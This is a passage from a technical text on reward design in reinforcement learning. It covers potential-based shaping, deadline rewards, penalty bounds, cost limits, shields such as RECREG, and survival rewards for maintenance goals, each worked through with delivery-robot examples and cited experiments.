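Potential-based shaping adds a bonus when the agent makes progress and subtracts the same amount when the agent undoes it. In Klassen's row of positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 give each forward move a reward of −1 + 3 = 2 and each backward move a reward of −1 − 3 = −4. Moving forward and then back gives a total reward of −2, the same as without shaping.

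The reason this works in general is that the extra rewards cancel. Over the first n steps, their discounted sum is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γ^(n−1)(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials in between each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same, including near-optimal ones.

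For the delivery robot, let Φ be minus the number of moves to the room, with γ = 0.99. From 20 moves away, a move towards the room earns an extra 0.99 × (−19) + 20 = 1.19, staying put earns 0.2, and moving away loses 0.79. The reward for staying put doesn't make standing still the better strategy. A robot that stands there forever collects 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20 in total, while one that goes straight to the room collects the same 20 plus the goal reward. Shaping gives the agent useful feedback on its first move without changing the relative value of complete runs.

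If an episode can end, Φ has to be zero in the final state. Otherwise γ^TΦ(s_T) remains in the sum, and its size depends on when and where the episode ended. The robot's potential meets this condition in the room, because the distance there is zero. If a fall down the stairs also ends the episode, the designer has to set Φ to zero in that final state too, or the leftover term will act as an unplanned reward or penalty for falling.

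The subtraction in the formula is essential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts it with direct shaping, which rewards the agent at each step with the current value of Φ rather than for improving it. Suppose the robot receives 20 minus its distance at every step, and the episode ends when it enters the room. It can earn 19 per step forever by stopping one cell short, for a discounted total of 1,900 at γ = 0.99, and it would lose almost all of this by going in.

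Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best. The only other change they allowed was multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, their proof relied on an assumption about the transition probabilities that Jenner and colleagues weakened in 2022. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the method to potentials that change over time, according to the same notes.

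The theorem guarantees the right optimum, but how fast the agent learns depends on the choice of Φ. The ideal potential would be the best achievable return from each state, but if the designer knew that, the agent would have little left to learn. In one experiment that Klassen presents, an agent crosses a grid on which each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of −1. The designer estimates that each move brings the agent 0.8 cells closer to the goal, so the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Another experiment adds numbered flags that the agent must collect in order, and the potential depends on how many flags remain.

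A misleading potential sends the agent in the wrong direction at first, and the agent then has to unlearn it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* covers learners that store a Q-value, an estimate of future return, for each action in each state. It shows that a learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with Φ added to its estimates, so the potential acts as an initial guess that experience can correct.

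### Meeting a deadline

A deadline changes what the designer should reward, because under F≤k *room* arriving at step 2 is no better than arriving at step k, and arriving at step k + 1 does not satisfy the goal. The state already includes the timer and the record of visits, so the designer can give no reward until step k and then a reward of 1 if the robot has visited the room. Discounting is unnecessary because every episode has the same length, and without it the expected return is the probability of meeting the deadline.

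In the two-route example, this reward leads the agent to choose the right route for any deadline. With 10 steps allowed, the door succeeds with probability 0.9 and the corridor never does, so the agent takes the door. With 20 steps, the corridor is certain to succeed, so the agent takes it.

Liu, Lu and colleagues argue in *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning* that designers often confuse meeting a deadline with arriving as soon as possible. In a deterministic world, the fastest policy meets the deadline whenever any policy can. When delays are random, the policy that is fastest on average can be more likely to miss the deadline. For example, if one route always takes 10 steps and another takes 2 steps 80% of the time and 20 steps otherwise, the second is faster on average, at 5.6 steps, but it misses a 10-step deadline one time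 in five, while the first always meets it.

A reward at the deadline is sparse, so Liu and colleagues considered adding a reward for each reduction in distance, but found that this brought back the preference for speed. In their example, the target is three moves away and the deadline is five steps. Their formula gives 1 for each move closer and 10 for being at the target at the deadline, but the 10 replaces the last step's progress reward. Without discounting, an agent that arrives at step 3 or 4 earns 13, while one that arrives at step 5 earns 12. Discounting favours early arrival further. The fault is in their formula, although they call it potential-based. With no discounting and a potential of zero at the deadline, correct potential-based shaping would add 3 to every run, whether successful or not.

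Their solution rewards progress before arrival and then subtracts the same amount over the remaining steps, so that every successful run has a return of 10. A later version gives every failed run a return of −10. A policy that succeeds with probability P then has an expected return of 20P − 10, so a policy whose expected return is within 1 of the best possible has a success rate within 5 percentage points of the best possible. The state has to be larger, because it must record the rewards already received as well as the time left.

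Liu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated motor that had to turn to a target angle while avoiding an unsafe region. With a deadline of 15 steps, the method succeeded in 86.5% of tests, compared with 76.1% for a reward derived from a temporal logic formula and 5.9% for one based on distance. With 30 steps, the rates were 100%, 99.9% and 16%. The advantage over the temporal logic reward nearly disappeared with the longer deadline, as one would expect if an agent that hurries meets a loose deadline anyway.

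### How large the goal reward has to be

In the earlier examples without shaping, the size of the goal reward did not matter because nothing else gave a reward. It matters when other states are also rewarded. *Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-Based Planning Agents* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) reports that designers usually pick an arbitrary large number such as 9999, which fails if some other state has a similarly large reward. The paper studies agents that predict the results of action sequences, choose the sequence with the highest total reward, carry out its first action and then plan again. It assumes a deterministic world, an accurate model and no negative rewards. If the agent's wheels could slip, for example, no goal reward could guarantee that it arrives by a given step.

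For the agent to choose a path to the goal, some path through the goal must earn more than every path that avoids it. An and colleagues give a simple condition that ensures this. If the agent has J steps to reach a goal with reward r(g), then

γ^J r(g) > Σ γ^t r(sₜ)

must hold for every path that avoids the goal. The left side is what the goal is worth at the last permitted step, when discounting has reduced it most.

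Suppose the charging dock pays 1 per step, the room is next to it, and the robot plans 10 steps ahead with γ = 0.99. Staying on the dock earns about 10.5, counting the present step, and 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904, so the condition requires a goal reward above about 10.5 / 0.904 ≈ 11.6. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because any goal reward above 1 makes the best plan include the room. The robot can plan to stay on the dock until the tenth step and then go in.

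The guarantee doesn't ensure that the robot enters, because the proof compares complete plans and the agent carries out only the first action of each. With a goal reward of 20, well above the bound, postponing entry by one step gains 1 from the dock and loses only 1% of 20, or 0.2. The best plan is therefore to enter at the tenth step. The robot stays on the dock for one step, plans another 10 steps ahead, and again puts off entering until the end, so it never goes in. In this example, a goal reward above 100 would solve the problem, since delaying by a step would then lose more than the 1 gained from the dock. Alternatively, the planner could count down to a fixed deadline instead of looking 10 steps ahead each time.

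An and colleagues extend their condition to several goals ranked by preference. The reward for the least preferred goal must satisfy the original inequality, and the reward for each better goal must be more than J times the reward for any goal below it. The factor is J because a path could collect the lesser reward at each of the J steps. With J = 10 and a lowest reward of 12, the next reward must exceed 120 and the one above it must exceed 1,200.

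## Encoding an avoidance goal as a penalty, a cost limit or a blocked action

The goal G ¬*stairs* fails at one identifiable step, when the robot enters the stairwell, so a designer can attach a consequence to that step. A penalty reduces the agent's reward for a violation, but the agent may still enter the stairwell if other rewards outweigh the penalty. A cost limit caps violations at a level the designer accepts. A shield blocks the actions that could lead to the stairwell, whatever reward they would bring.

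### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose that entering the stairwell ends the episode with a reward of −C, and that all other rewards lie between 0 and r_max. A policy that never enters the stairwell then has a return of at least 0. Compare it with a risky policy that enters within H steps with probability at least q. The risky policy's other rewards add up to at most r_max/(1 − γ). Its penalty, when it comes within H steps, keeps at least a fraction γ^H of its size after discounting, so it lowers the expected return by at least qγ^H C. The expected return of the risky policy is therefore at most

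r_max/(1 − γ) − qγ^H C,

which is negative if

C > r_max / (qγ^H(1 − γ)).

If the penalty is above this bound, the risky policy ranks below every safe one. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 100, the bound is about 273 when a fall is certain (q = 1). If the policy leads to a fall once in 1,000 runs (q = 0.001), the bound rises to about 273,000.

No single penalty is high enough for every building. Suppose the penalty C is 273, and a shortcut past the stairwell earns an extra reward of 1 but carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of a fall. A robot that falls incurs the penalty and loses at most 100 in future rewards, for a total loss of at most 373. The expected loss is therefore at most 0.373, which is less than the extra reward, so the robot takes the shortcut. A large enough C would deter it, but another building could have a shortcut with a risk so small that the robot would still take it.

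Discounting causes a further problem when no policy is completely safe. With γ = 0.99, a certain fall at step 500 has an expected discounted penalty of 0.0066C, while a 1% chance of an immediate fall has one of 0.01C. If the two policies are otherwise equal, the agent chooses the one that is certain to fall, however large C is.

C can be calculated from the number of states in the environment. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) does this for systems that switch between an experimental controller and a trusted backup. Its theorem covers a deterministic environment with n states and no negative rewards. The reward in every unsafe state is replaced with −r_max/(γⁿ(1 − γ)), which corresponds to the bound above with H = n and q = 1. H can be set to n because a policy that looks only at the current state either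 reaches an unsafe state within n steps or repeats a safe loop forever.

The theorem also provides a test, since a safe policy exists if and only if the best return under the new rewards is at least 0. In that case, the policy with the best return is safe and earns as much of the original reward as any safe policy can.

For the delivery robot, with 4,040 states and wheels that never slip, the formula gives a penalty of about 4 × 10¹⁹. Miller and colleagues extend the formula to random transitions by also dividing by the smallest probability that any path of n steps can have. They use bⁿ as a lower bound on that probability, where b is the smallest non-zero transition probability. With b = 0.05, the robot's penalty would have more than 5,000 digits, too large for a 64-bit floating-point number, which can only go up to about 10³⁰⁸.

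In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the maximum length of an episode, which was 150 or 400 steps. With their discount factor of 0.995 and a maximum reward of 1, this gives penalties of about 424 and 1,485. They trained neural networks to choose between controllers for simulated vehicles and aircraft that follow a leader. The trained networks avoided collisions in the single-follower tests, including from starting conditions not used in training. However, the theorem is about the best policy, which training doesn't always find. Miller and colleagues evaluated the network after each of 20 training rounds and kept the best-performing safe version. In one scenario, they had to double the number of units per layer to get a safe version.

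### Penalties at the point of no return

A much smaller penalty is enough if the designer only needs the best policy to be safe. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) derive a penalty threshold for deterministic systems. Their analysis uses the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. Outside the kernel, failure is inevitable, and they assume it happens within T_f steps.

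To make the best policy safe, the penalty has to make leaving the kernel worse than staying in it. Suppose again that all other rewards lie between 0 and r_max. An agent that leaves can earn r_max on the step that takes it out, and then r_max on each of up to T_f + 1 further steps, counting the one on which it fails. The penalty keeps at least a fraction γ^(T_f) of its size, measured from the first state outside the kernel. Staying is worth at least 0, so leaving is worse if

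C > [r_max/γ + r_max(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ)] / γ^(T_f).

Suppose the floor in front of the stairwell slopes, and a robot that drives onto the slope slides into the stairwell within five steps. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of about 7.2 is enough.

The penalty of 7.2 is far below 273 because it guarantees only that the best policy is safe. Under this penalty, a robot that earns 1 per step for 100 steps and then falls has a return of about 61, while a safe robot that stands idle has a return of 0. The first robot would earn more by keeping off the slope after its hundredth step, so its policy is not the best one. But a learning algorithm that doesn't find the best policy could end with an unsafe one.

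The threshold grows quickly when failure can take many steps and the discount factor γ is low. If failure can take 100 steps, the formula gives about 177 for γ = 0.99 but about 418,000 for γ = 0.9. The designer may not know T_f or the exact kernel, but Massiani and colleagues show that any penalty above the threshold gives the same best policies, so the designer can choose one that is higher than necessary.

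Very large penalties can make training harder. Massiani and colleagues warn that they may lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and recommend the smallest penalty that still enforces the avoidance goal. An agent that has received the penalty a few times may also learn not to act at all.

### When failing costs less than carrying on

The first bound and the theorem of Miller and colleagues both apply only if no ordinary reward is negative. A step cost, such as the reward of −1 for every step before arrival, breaks this condition.

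With γ = 0.99, a robot that receives a reward of −1 at every step forever has a return of −100. If a fall down a stairwell ends the episode with a reward of −50, falling immediately gives a higher return than continuing forever. The agent may therefore choose to fall despite the penalty, because ending the episode also ends the step penalties.

Whether it does so depends on the distance to the room. Reaching a room 20 steps away incurs a total penalty of 18.2, so the robot goes there. At 69 steps, the total passes 50, and a robot next to the stairwell loses less reward by driving in. The same rewards can therefore produce safe behaviour in a small test building and a deliberate fall in a larger one.

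A penalty above 100 prevents this, since a run without a fall loses at most 100. Rewarding the robot for each step before a fall would also make a fall less attractive. The general threshold that Massiani and colleagues derive already covers negative rewards. It depends on the lowest return an agent can be left with inside the viability kernel, so it is higher when that return is −100 than when it is 0. The test that Miller and colleagues propose no longer works, because even a perfectly safe policy now has a negative return.

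### Limiting the expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps violations separate from the reward. The designer defines a cost c, such as 1 for every step in the stairwell and 0 otherwise, and a limit d. The agent's problem is then to

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d.

Some versions leave the cost undiscounted. In either case, a designer who sets d no longer has to work out how many parcels a fall is worth.

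The Lagrangian method solves this problem by turning the limit back into a penalty. It introduces a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and combines the two totals:

L(π, λ) = E[Σ γ^t r_t] − λ(E[Σ γ^t c_t] − d).

For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step is r − λc. The algorithm adjusts λ as it learns:

1. It improves the policy for the current λ.
2. It measures the policy's expected cost J.
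3. It replaces λ with max(0, λ + η(J − d)), where η is a small step size, and starts again.

The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the cost limit and falls while the policy is below it, so the algorithm in effect searches for the right penalty.

Even the right penalty may not lead to the right policy. Suppose the robot chooses once between a safe route worth 0 and a dangerous route worth 1, on which it always falls. The designer accepts a fall in up to 10% of runs. If the robot takes the dangerous route with probability θ and the penalty for a fall is λ, its expected return is θ(1 − λ). The best permitted policy is θ = 0.1, but the return is highest at θ = 1 when λ is below 1, and at θ = 0 when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, every θ gives the same expected return, so the robot has no reason to choose 0.1 over 1. An algorithm that keeps adjusting λ around 1 can swing between always falling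 and never falling.

This example is simplified from one by Massiani and colleagues, who conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk. The difficulty disappears if the limit is zero, because the agent must then stay inside the viability kernel, where it faces an ordinary decision problem. In that case, any penalty above their threshold leads to a safe and optimal policy.

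A cost limit also restricts an average, and as with the battery reward, the average can differ from the probability of a violation. Suppose one robot spends a single step in the stairwell in every run, while another stays out in 99 runs of 100 and spends 100 steps there in the remaining run. Without discounting, both have an expected cost of 1, so any limit either allows both or rules out both, even though the first robot violates G ¬*stairs* in every run and the second in only 1 run of 100.

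Discounting the cost also distorts the limit. With γ = 0.99, being in the stairwell only at step 459 adds about 0.0099 to the discounted cost. A policy that does this in every run therefore satisfies a limit of 0.01, even though it always violates the avoidance goal.

To limit the probability of a violation instead, the designer can leave the cost undiscounted and end the run at the first violation. The total cost is then 1 if the run has a violation and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost equals the probability of a violation. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) achieves the same effect with eventual discounting, which starts to discount only after the violation. A cost of 1 then recurs at every step for ever, so a violating run has a total cost of 1/(1 − γ), however late the violation comes. At γ = 0.99, the expected cost is therefore 100 times the probability of a violation.

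Some evidence suggests that plain penalties can work as well as algorithms designed for cost limits. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which penalty methods outperformed constrained policy optimisation, a well-known algorithm for cost limits. Both approaches usually let the agent violate the goal during training, because it learns the penalty or cost of a violation by incurring it.

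### Building a shield

A shield prevents violations during training as well, provided that its model of the environment is right. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea from earlier work, some of it by Bloem, on software that corrects another program's outputs while it runs. They build the shield before training starts:

1. The designer writes the safety property as an automaton that reads the trace and enters an error state as soon as it has read a bad prefix. For G ¬*stairs*, one ordinary state and one error state are enough. For "never stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row", the automaton also counts the steps.
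2. The designer supplies a model of the environment, a second automaton that describes which labels can follow which actions. The model can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it must allow for everything that can really happen.
3. An algorithm combines the two automata and forms the set W of all combined states without an error.
4. It removes from W every state in which the environment can produce an observation that leaves the agent without an action that stays in W. It repeats this until no more states drop out.
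5. During training and afterwards, the shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in W.

On the sloping floor, the cells next to the stairwell are removed from W first, because a robot there slides into the stairwell whatever it does. The cells behind them are removed next, and so on until W contains no part of the slope. The shield therefore blocks the move onto the slope, up to five steps before the robot would fall. In a deterministic environment with an exact model, W is the viability kernel.

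A filter that only checks whether the next state is safe would let the robot drive onto the slope. Miller and colleagues show that looking a fixed number of steps ahead doesn't solve this in general, because failure can become inevitable before it comes within that range.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate shielding with a 100-litre water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain away in the three seconds after it closes.

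The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. If it replaces actions, the designer can give the agent a penalty for the forbidden action or the reward that the replacement earned. In both cases, the learned policy may still propose forbidden actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never violates the specification if the model covers everything the environment can do. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation that no later choice can rule out. The shield is therefore no stricter than its model requires, but a coarse model can make it very strict. If the designer's model allows for the wheels slipping sideways anywhere, the shield may close a corridor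 beside the stairwell entirely, even if such slips happen once in a million moves.

### Why no blocked action secures a liveness goal

A shield works because a safety goal can be enforced one action at a time. If every action keeps the robot in W, the trace never contains a bad prefix, so the whole trace satisfies the property. The shield requires no information about where the robot is going.

A liveness goal can't be split into checks on single actions in this way. Suppose a shield for F *room* allows only actions that keep the room reachable. Waiting on the dock for one step keeps the room reachable, so the shield allows the robot to wait at every step. The robot can therefore wait forever and violate F *room*, even though no single action made the room unreachable.

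If the goal has a deadline, the shield can block actions that would make the robot miss it. If the room is 20 steps away and the robot must arrive within 100, the shield can let the robot wait until step 80 and then block every action except the next move along the route. This works only if the moves are reliable. If the wheels may slip at any step, a model without probabilities includes runs in which they slip every time. No action then guarantees that the robot will meet the deadline, so W doesn't contain the starting state.

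A liveness requirement can also leave the agent without a best policy. Miller and colleagues point out that this can happen when an agent must maximise reward and also reach a target with certainty. Suppose the dock gives a reward of 1 per step, and the robot must eventually leave it for the room, where it gets no reward. Leaving after n steps gives a return of (1 − 0.99ⁿ)/0.01 at γ = 0.99. This approaches 100 as n grows, but only a robot that never leaves gets 100. Any policy that meets the requirement can therefore be improved by leaving one step later. For a hard safety requirement, Miller and colleagues prove that a best safe policy exists whenever a safe policy does.

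### Shields in the first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the Atari submarine game Seaquest, and the water tank. They report build times for most of the shields, all two seconds or less.

In the smaller grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying too long on a bomb. Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards. A large penalty for unsafe actions, though harmless in theory, made learning worse in this case. The agent trained with that penalty instead of a shield did not reach the highest reward, while the shielded agent and the ordinary unshielded agent both did.

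In the driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing without a diver unless oxygen was low. It prevented all violations of these rules without changing the score. In the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but they found it much sooner with one.

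Penalties for blocked actions did not always help. In the larger grid world, which had a moving opponent, the agent could submit a ranked list of up to three actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one. Only the version with three ranked actions and no penalties found the best path.

These experiments provide good evidence that a shield need not slow learning and can speed it up by cutting out useless trials. They provide less evidence about shields built from imperfect models, because in both grid worlds Alshiekh and colleagues built the shield from an exact description of the environment, which a designer of a physical robot would rarely have.

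### Shielding without a known model

RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's method, is a shield for environments whose transition probabilities the designer may not know. It limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state instead of guarding against the worst case, so a one-in-a-million chance of slipping no longer makes the shield block the agent from entering a corridor.

The agent learns a task policy that maximises reward and a backup policy that minimises the probability of ever violating the safety property. Both policies take the state of the automaton for bad prefixes as input. At each step t, the task policy proposes an action, and RECREG estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and follows the backup policy from then on. If the estimate is below a threshold ε_t, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action.

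The thresholds for all steps add up to at most ε, the total risk the designer accepts. For example, with ε = 0.05 and 100 steps, each step could have a threshold of 0.0005. Goodall and Belardinelli state that the probability of a violation is then at most ε, provided that the backup policy's risk from the starting state is below ε.

As stated, this guarantee is too strong, because it leaves out the backup policy's initial risk. Suppose ε is 0.05, and the robot must begin with a crossing on which any policy falls with probability 0.04. The first threshold is 0.001, so the backup policy makes the crossing. If the second threshold is 0.049, the task policy may then take an action with a risk of 0.048. The total risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.048, or about 0.086. The designer can restore the guarantee by requiring that the initial risk and all the thresholds add up to at most ε. The omission makes no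 difference if the backup policy has no initial risk.

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how they obtain the probability of a violation:

- The exact mode calculates it from known transition probabilities, so the shield works from the first step of training.
- The model-based mode estimates the transition probabilities by counting what happens after each action.
- The model-free mode learns the probability of a violation directly, without a model.

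Both learning modes can make mistakes early on, when the agent has little data. The model-based mode has a statistical guarantee that applies once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. For the delivery robot, with a ten-step horizon and a tolerance of 0.01 for both the estimates and the chance of error, the guarantee requires tens of billions of trials of each action in each state, ignoring constant factors. It also assumes that any excessive risk shows up within a fixed number of steps, as it does when a car is already too close to an obstacle to stop.

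Goodall and Belardinelli compared the learning modes with other methods on nine small tasks. The table shows results for three of these tasks, giving the average return first and then the share of episodes without a violation. The Lagrangian method in the table is PPO-Lag, which adjusts its penalty during training. The results for the exact mode come from a separate comparison with another shield that needs known probabilities.

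| Method | Bridge Crossing (target 0.95) | Colour Bomb V2, property 3 (target 0.99) | Mini Pacman (target 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no safety measure | 0.303; 0.368 | 32.7; 0 | 0.989; 0.396 |
| Q-learning, fixed penalty | 0.998; 0.998 | 22.4; 0.947 | 0.925; 0.883 |
| Cost limit, Lagrangian | 0; 0.959 | 19.1; 0.968 | 0.978; 0.891 |
| RECREG, model-free | 0.998; 0.998 | 26.5; 0.979 | 0.912; 0.894 |
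| RECREG, model-based | 0.997; 0.998 | 23.2; 0.996 | 0.063; 0.984 |
| RECREG, exact | 1.000; 1.000 | 26.3; 0.997 | 0.995; 0.997 |

In Bridge Crossing, the Lagrangian method met its safety target but earned no reward. In Mini Pacman, the exact mode was both safe and successful. The model-free mode fell well short of the safety target, and the model-based mode came close to it only by giving up almost all reward. Knowing the transition probabilities mattered much more in Mini Pacman than the choice between a penalty, a cost limit and a learned shield.

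In the averages Goodall and Belardinelli report, each RECREG learning mode missed the safety target in four of the nine tasks, although they describe RECREG as meeting it in almost all cases. The fixed penalty missed the target in five tasks. The model-based mode missed by at most 2.3 percentage points, while the model-free mode and the fixed penalty missed by up to about 10 and 11 points. Some smaller misses are within the margin of error.

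The sign of the rewards also matters in RECREG, which assigns a value of 0 to every action the shield rejects so that the task policy stops proposing it. If ordinary rewards are negative, 0 is better than anything a permitted action can earn, and the task policy learns to propose rejected actions. The optimality proof therefore assumes non-negative rewards. One of the nine tasks, Media Streaming, has negative returns, so the proof doesn't cover it. The limit on risk still holds there because it doesn't depend on the task policy.

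For tasks with images as input, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains on runs simulated with that model. One of their Seaquest rules required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The deadline turns this achievement goal into a safety property. Adding RECREG to DreamerV3 reduced the violation rate from 17.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The average score was 2,700 with RECREG and 2,440 without it, a difference within the margin of error. A Lagrangian version of DreamerV3 had a slightly lower violation rate of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ but scored only 580.

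In Safety Gym, reducing violations lowered the return more. On the simplest of three navigation tasks, RECREG reduced the violation rate from 0.056 to 0.005, but the return fell from 22.2 to 17.3. The Lagrangian version had a higher return than RECREG, 19.1, but also a higher violation rate, 0.011.

The formal guarantee doesn't carry over to these larger tasks. In the Seaquest experiments, the threshold was 0.01 at every step, and an episode can last 27,000 steps, so the thresholds can add up to 270. The theorem gives a meaningful bound on the probability of a violation only when that total is below 1.

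## Why a maintenance goal is hard to reward when nothing marks success

For F *room*, the designer can reward the robot when it enters the room, and for G ¬*stairs*, the designer can penalize it when it enters the stairwell. For G *charged*, an event can mark failure, but none can mark success, because no finite trace can show that a strict maintenance goal has been met.

The avoidance goal G ¬*stairs* also has no event that marks success, but the robot can satisfy it by standing still. To keep its battery charged, the robot has to act repeatedly, and it needs an incentive to do so. The designer can reward it for every step on which the battery is charged or for every move towards a target level, but either choice changes the goal.

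### A reward for every step without a lapse

The usual substitute is a survival reward. The robot receives 1 on every step with its battery above 20%, and the first lapse ends the episode. Let T be the step of the first lapse, counting the start as step 0, with T infinite if no lapse ever comes. The robot collects 1 on steps 0 to T − 1, so its return is

1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ),

and its expected return is (1 − E[γ^T])/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a robot that never lapses has a return of 100, and one that lapses at step 100 has a return of 63.4.

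Now suppose the designer pays nothing for survival and gives a reward of −1 at the first lapse. The expected return is then −E[γ^T], and

survival return = (1 + penalty return)/(1 − γ).

The two schemes rank policies identically, because adding 1 and dividing by a positive constant doesn't change the order. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step is equivalent to a penalty of 100 for a lapse, plus a constant 100 added to every policy's return. This equivalence holds even if the robot also earns rewards for deliveries, so a designer can convert one scheme into the other. For example, if a policy is certain to fail within 100 steps, a penalty of 273 outweighs other rewards of up to 1 per step. That penalty corresponds to a survival reward of 2.73 per step.

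The robot can learn differently under the two schemes. The survival reward is the penalty of 100 with potential-based shaping added, where the potential is −100 in every ordinary state and 0 in the final one. Wiewiora's result implies that a learner that gets the survival reward and starts with all its estimates at zero makes the same updates as one that gets the penalty and starts with all its estimates at −100. The learner with the survival reward therefore starts as if it expected every action to cause an immediate lapse. Once it finds an action that works, it has little reason to try others.

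Because the rankings are the same, a maintenance goal with a survival reward behaves like an avoidance goal with a penalty, and late failures barely reduce the return. A lapse at step 1,000 lowers the return of 100 by only about 0.004.

This matters most when no policy can prevent lapses forever, as with a robot whose wheels may slip on any trip. Suppose the chance of a first lapse is the same number h at every step. The survival return is then (1 − h)/(1 − γ(1 − h)), which gives these values at γ = 0.99:

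| Chance of a lapse at each step | Average time before the first lapse | Survival return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 100 steps | 49.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 steps | 90.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10,000 steps | 99.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100,000 steps | 99.9 |

All four policies meet G *charged* with probability zero, so the probability of success cannot rank them. The survival reward ranks them sensibly, but the last tenfold improvement in reliability raises the return by only 0.9, less than the reward for a single step. The robot would give up that improvement for an extra reward of 1 at the start.

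Removing the discount breaks the equivalence. With γ = 1, the survival return is the expected time before the first lapse. This is infinite for any policy with some chance of never lapsing, so the return is the same whether that chance is 1% or 99%. The penalty version's expected return is minus the probability of a lapse, which ranks policies exactly by how likely they are to meet G *charged*. All four policies in the table get the lowest possible return, −1, because each is certain to lapse eventually.

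A survival reward can also lead an agent to neglect the rest of the task. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward and receives a bonus for staying alive. One agent, trained without discounting, learned to satisfy only the maintenance part of the task, staying in place to collect the bonus instead of moving forward.

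### When the robot can lapse and carry on

A robot with its battery at 19% can usually still reach the dock, and in a continuing task the designer wants it to. The designer might therefore let the run continue after a lapse, and give a reward of 1 on every step with the battery above 20% and 0 on every other step. The return then measures the discounted time the battery is above 20%, and no longer depends on whether that time is unbroken.

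We can compare three policies at γ = 0.99. Under policy X, the battery is low at step 0 and charged at every later step. Under policy Y, there is a 0.9 probability that the battery always stays charged; otherwise, it fails at step 0 and never recovers. Under policy Z, the battery is low at steps 9, 19, 29 and so on, and charged at all other steps.

| Policy | Return if the run continues | Return if a lapse ends the run | Chance of meeting G *charged* |
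|---|---|---|---|
| X | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 90 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Z | 90.4 | 8.6 | 0 |

If the run continues after a lapse, the agent chooses X, which violates the goal every time, over Y, which meets it nine times in ten. X loses only the reward for its first step, while Y loses all its reward in one run out of ten. If the episode ends at the first lapse, the agent chooses Y instead. X then earns nothing, and Y still averages 90 because its failed runs already earned nothing.

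If the designer meant "reach, then hold" (F G *charged*), X's high score would be appropriate, since X meets that goal with certainty. But Z also scores higher than Y, even though Z violates that goal in every run. The return doesn't measure recurrence (G F *charged*) either. A robot that is charged for only one step in every ten satisfies recurrence but has a return of about 10, far below Y's, although Y fails to satisfy recurrence in a tenth of its runs.

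Ending the episode also has a drawback, because the robot never trains on what to do after a lapse. If its battery falls to 19% in the building, it may behave arbitrarily. As a compromise, a reward machine can give a reward of 1 per charged step before the first lapse and 0.1 per charged step afterwards, without ending the run. X then scores 9.9 and Y still scores 90, so the ranking is right in this case, and a robot that has lapsed still gains by recharging. The smaller the later reward, the closer this scheme comes to the survival reward.

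### When a time limit looks like a failure

A run that satisfies G *charged* never ends, but training has to, so designers usually stop each episode after a fixed number of steps and reset the robot. Resetting also exposes the robot to more varied situations. A successful maintenance run ends only at this cut-off, and Pardo and colleagues report that designers commonly and wrongly treat it as the end of the task.

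The mistake does its damage through bootstrapping, the practice of estimating the value of a state partly from other estimates. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, a typical learner moves its estimate for the previous state towards a target:

- r + γv(s′) if the episode continues, where v(s′) is the current estimate for s′;
- r alone if the episode has ended, because no reward can follow.

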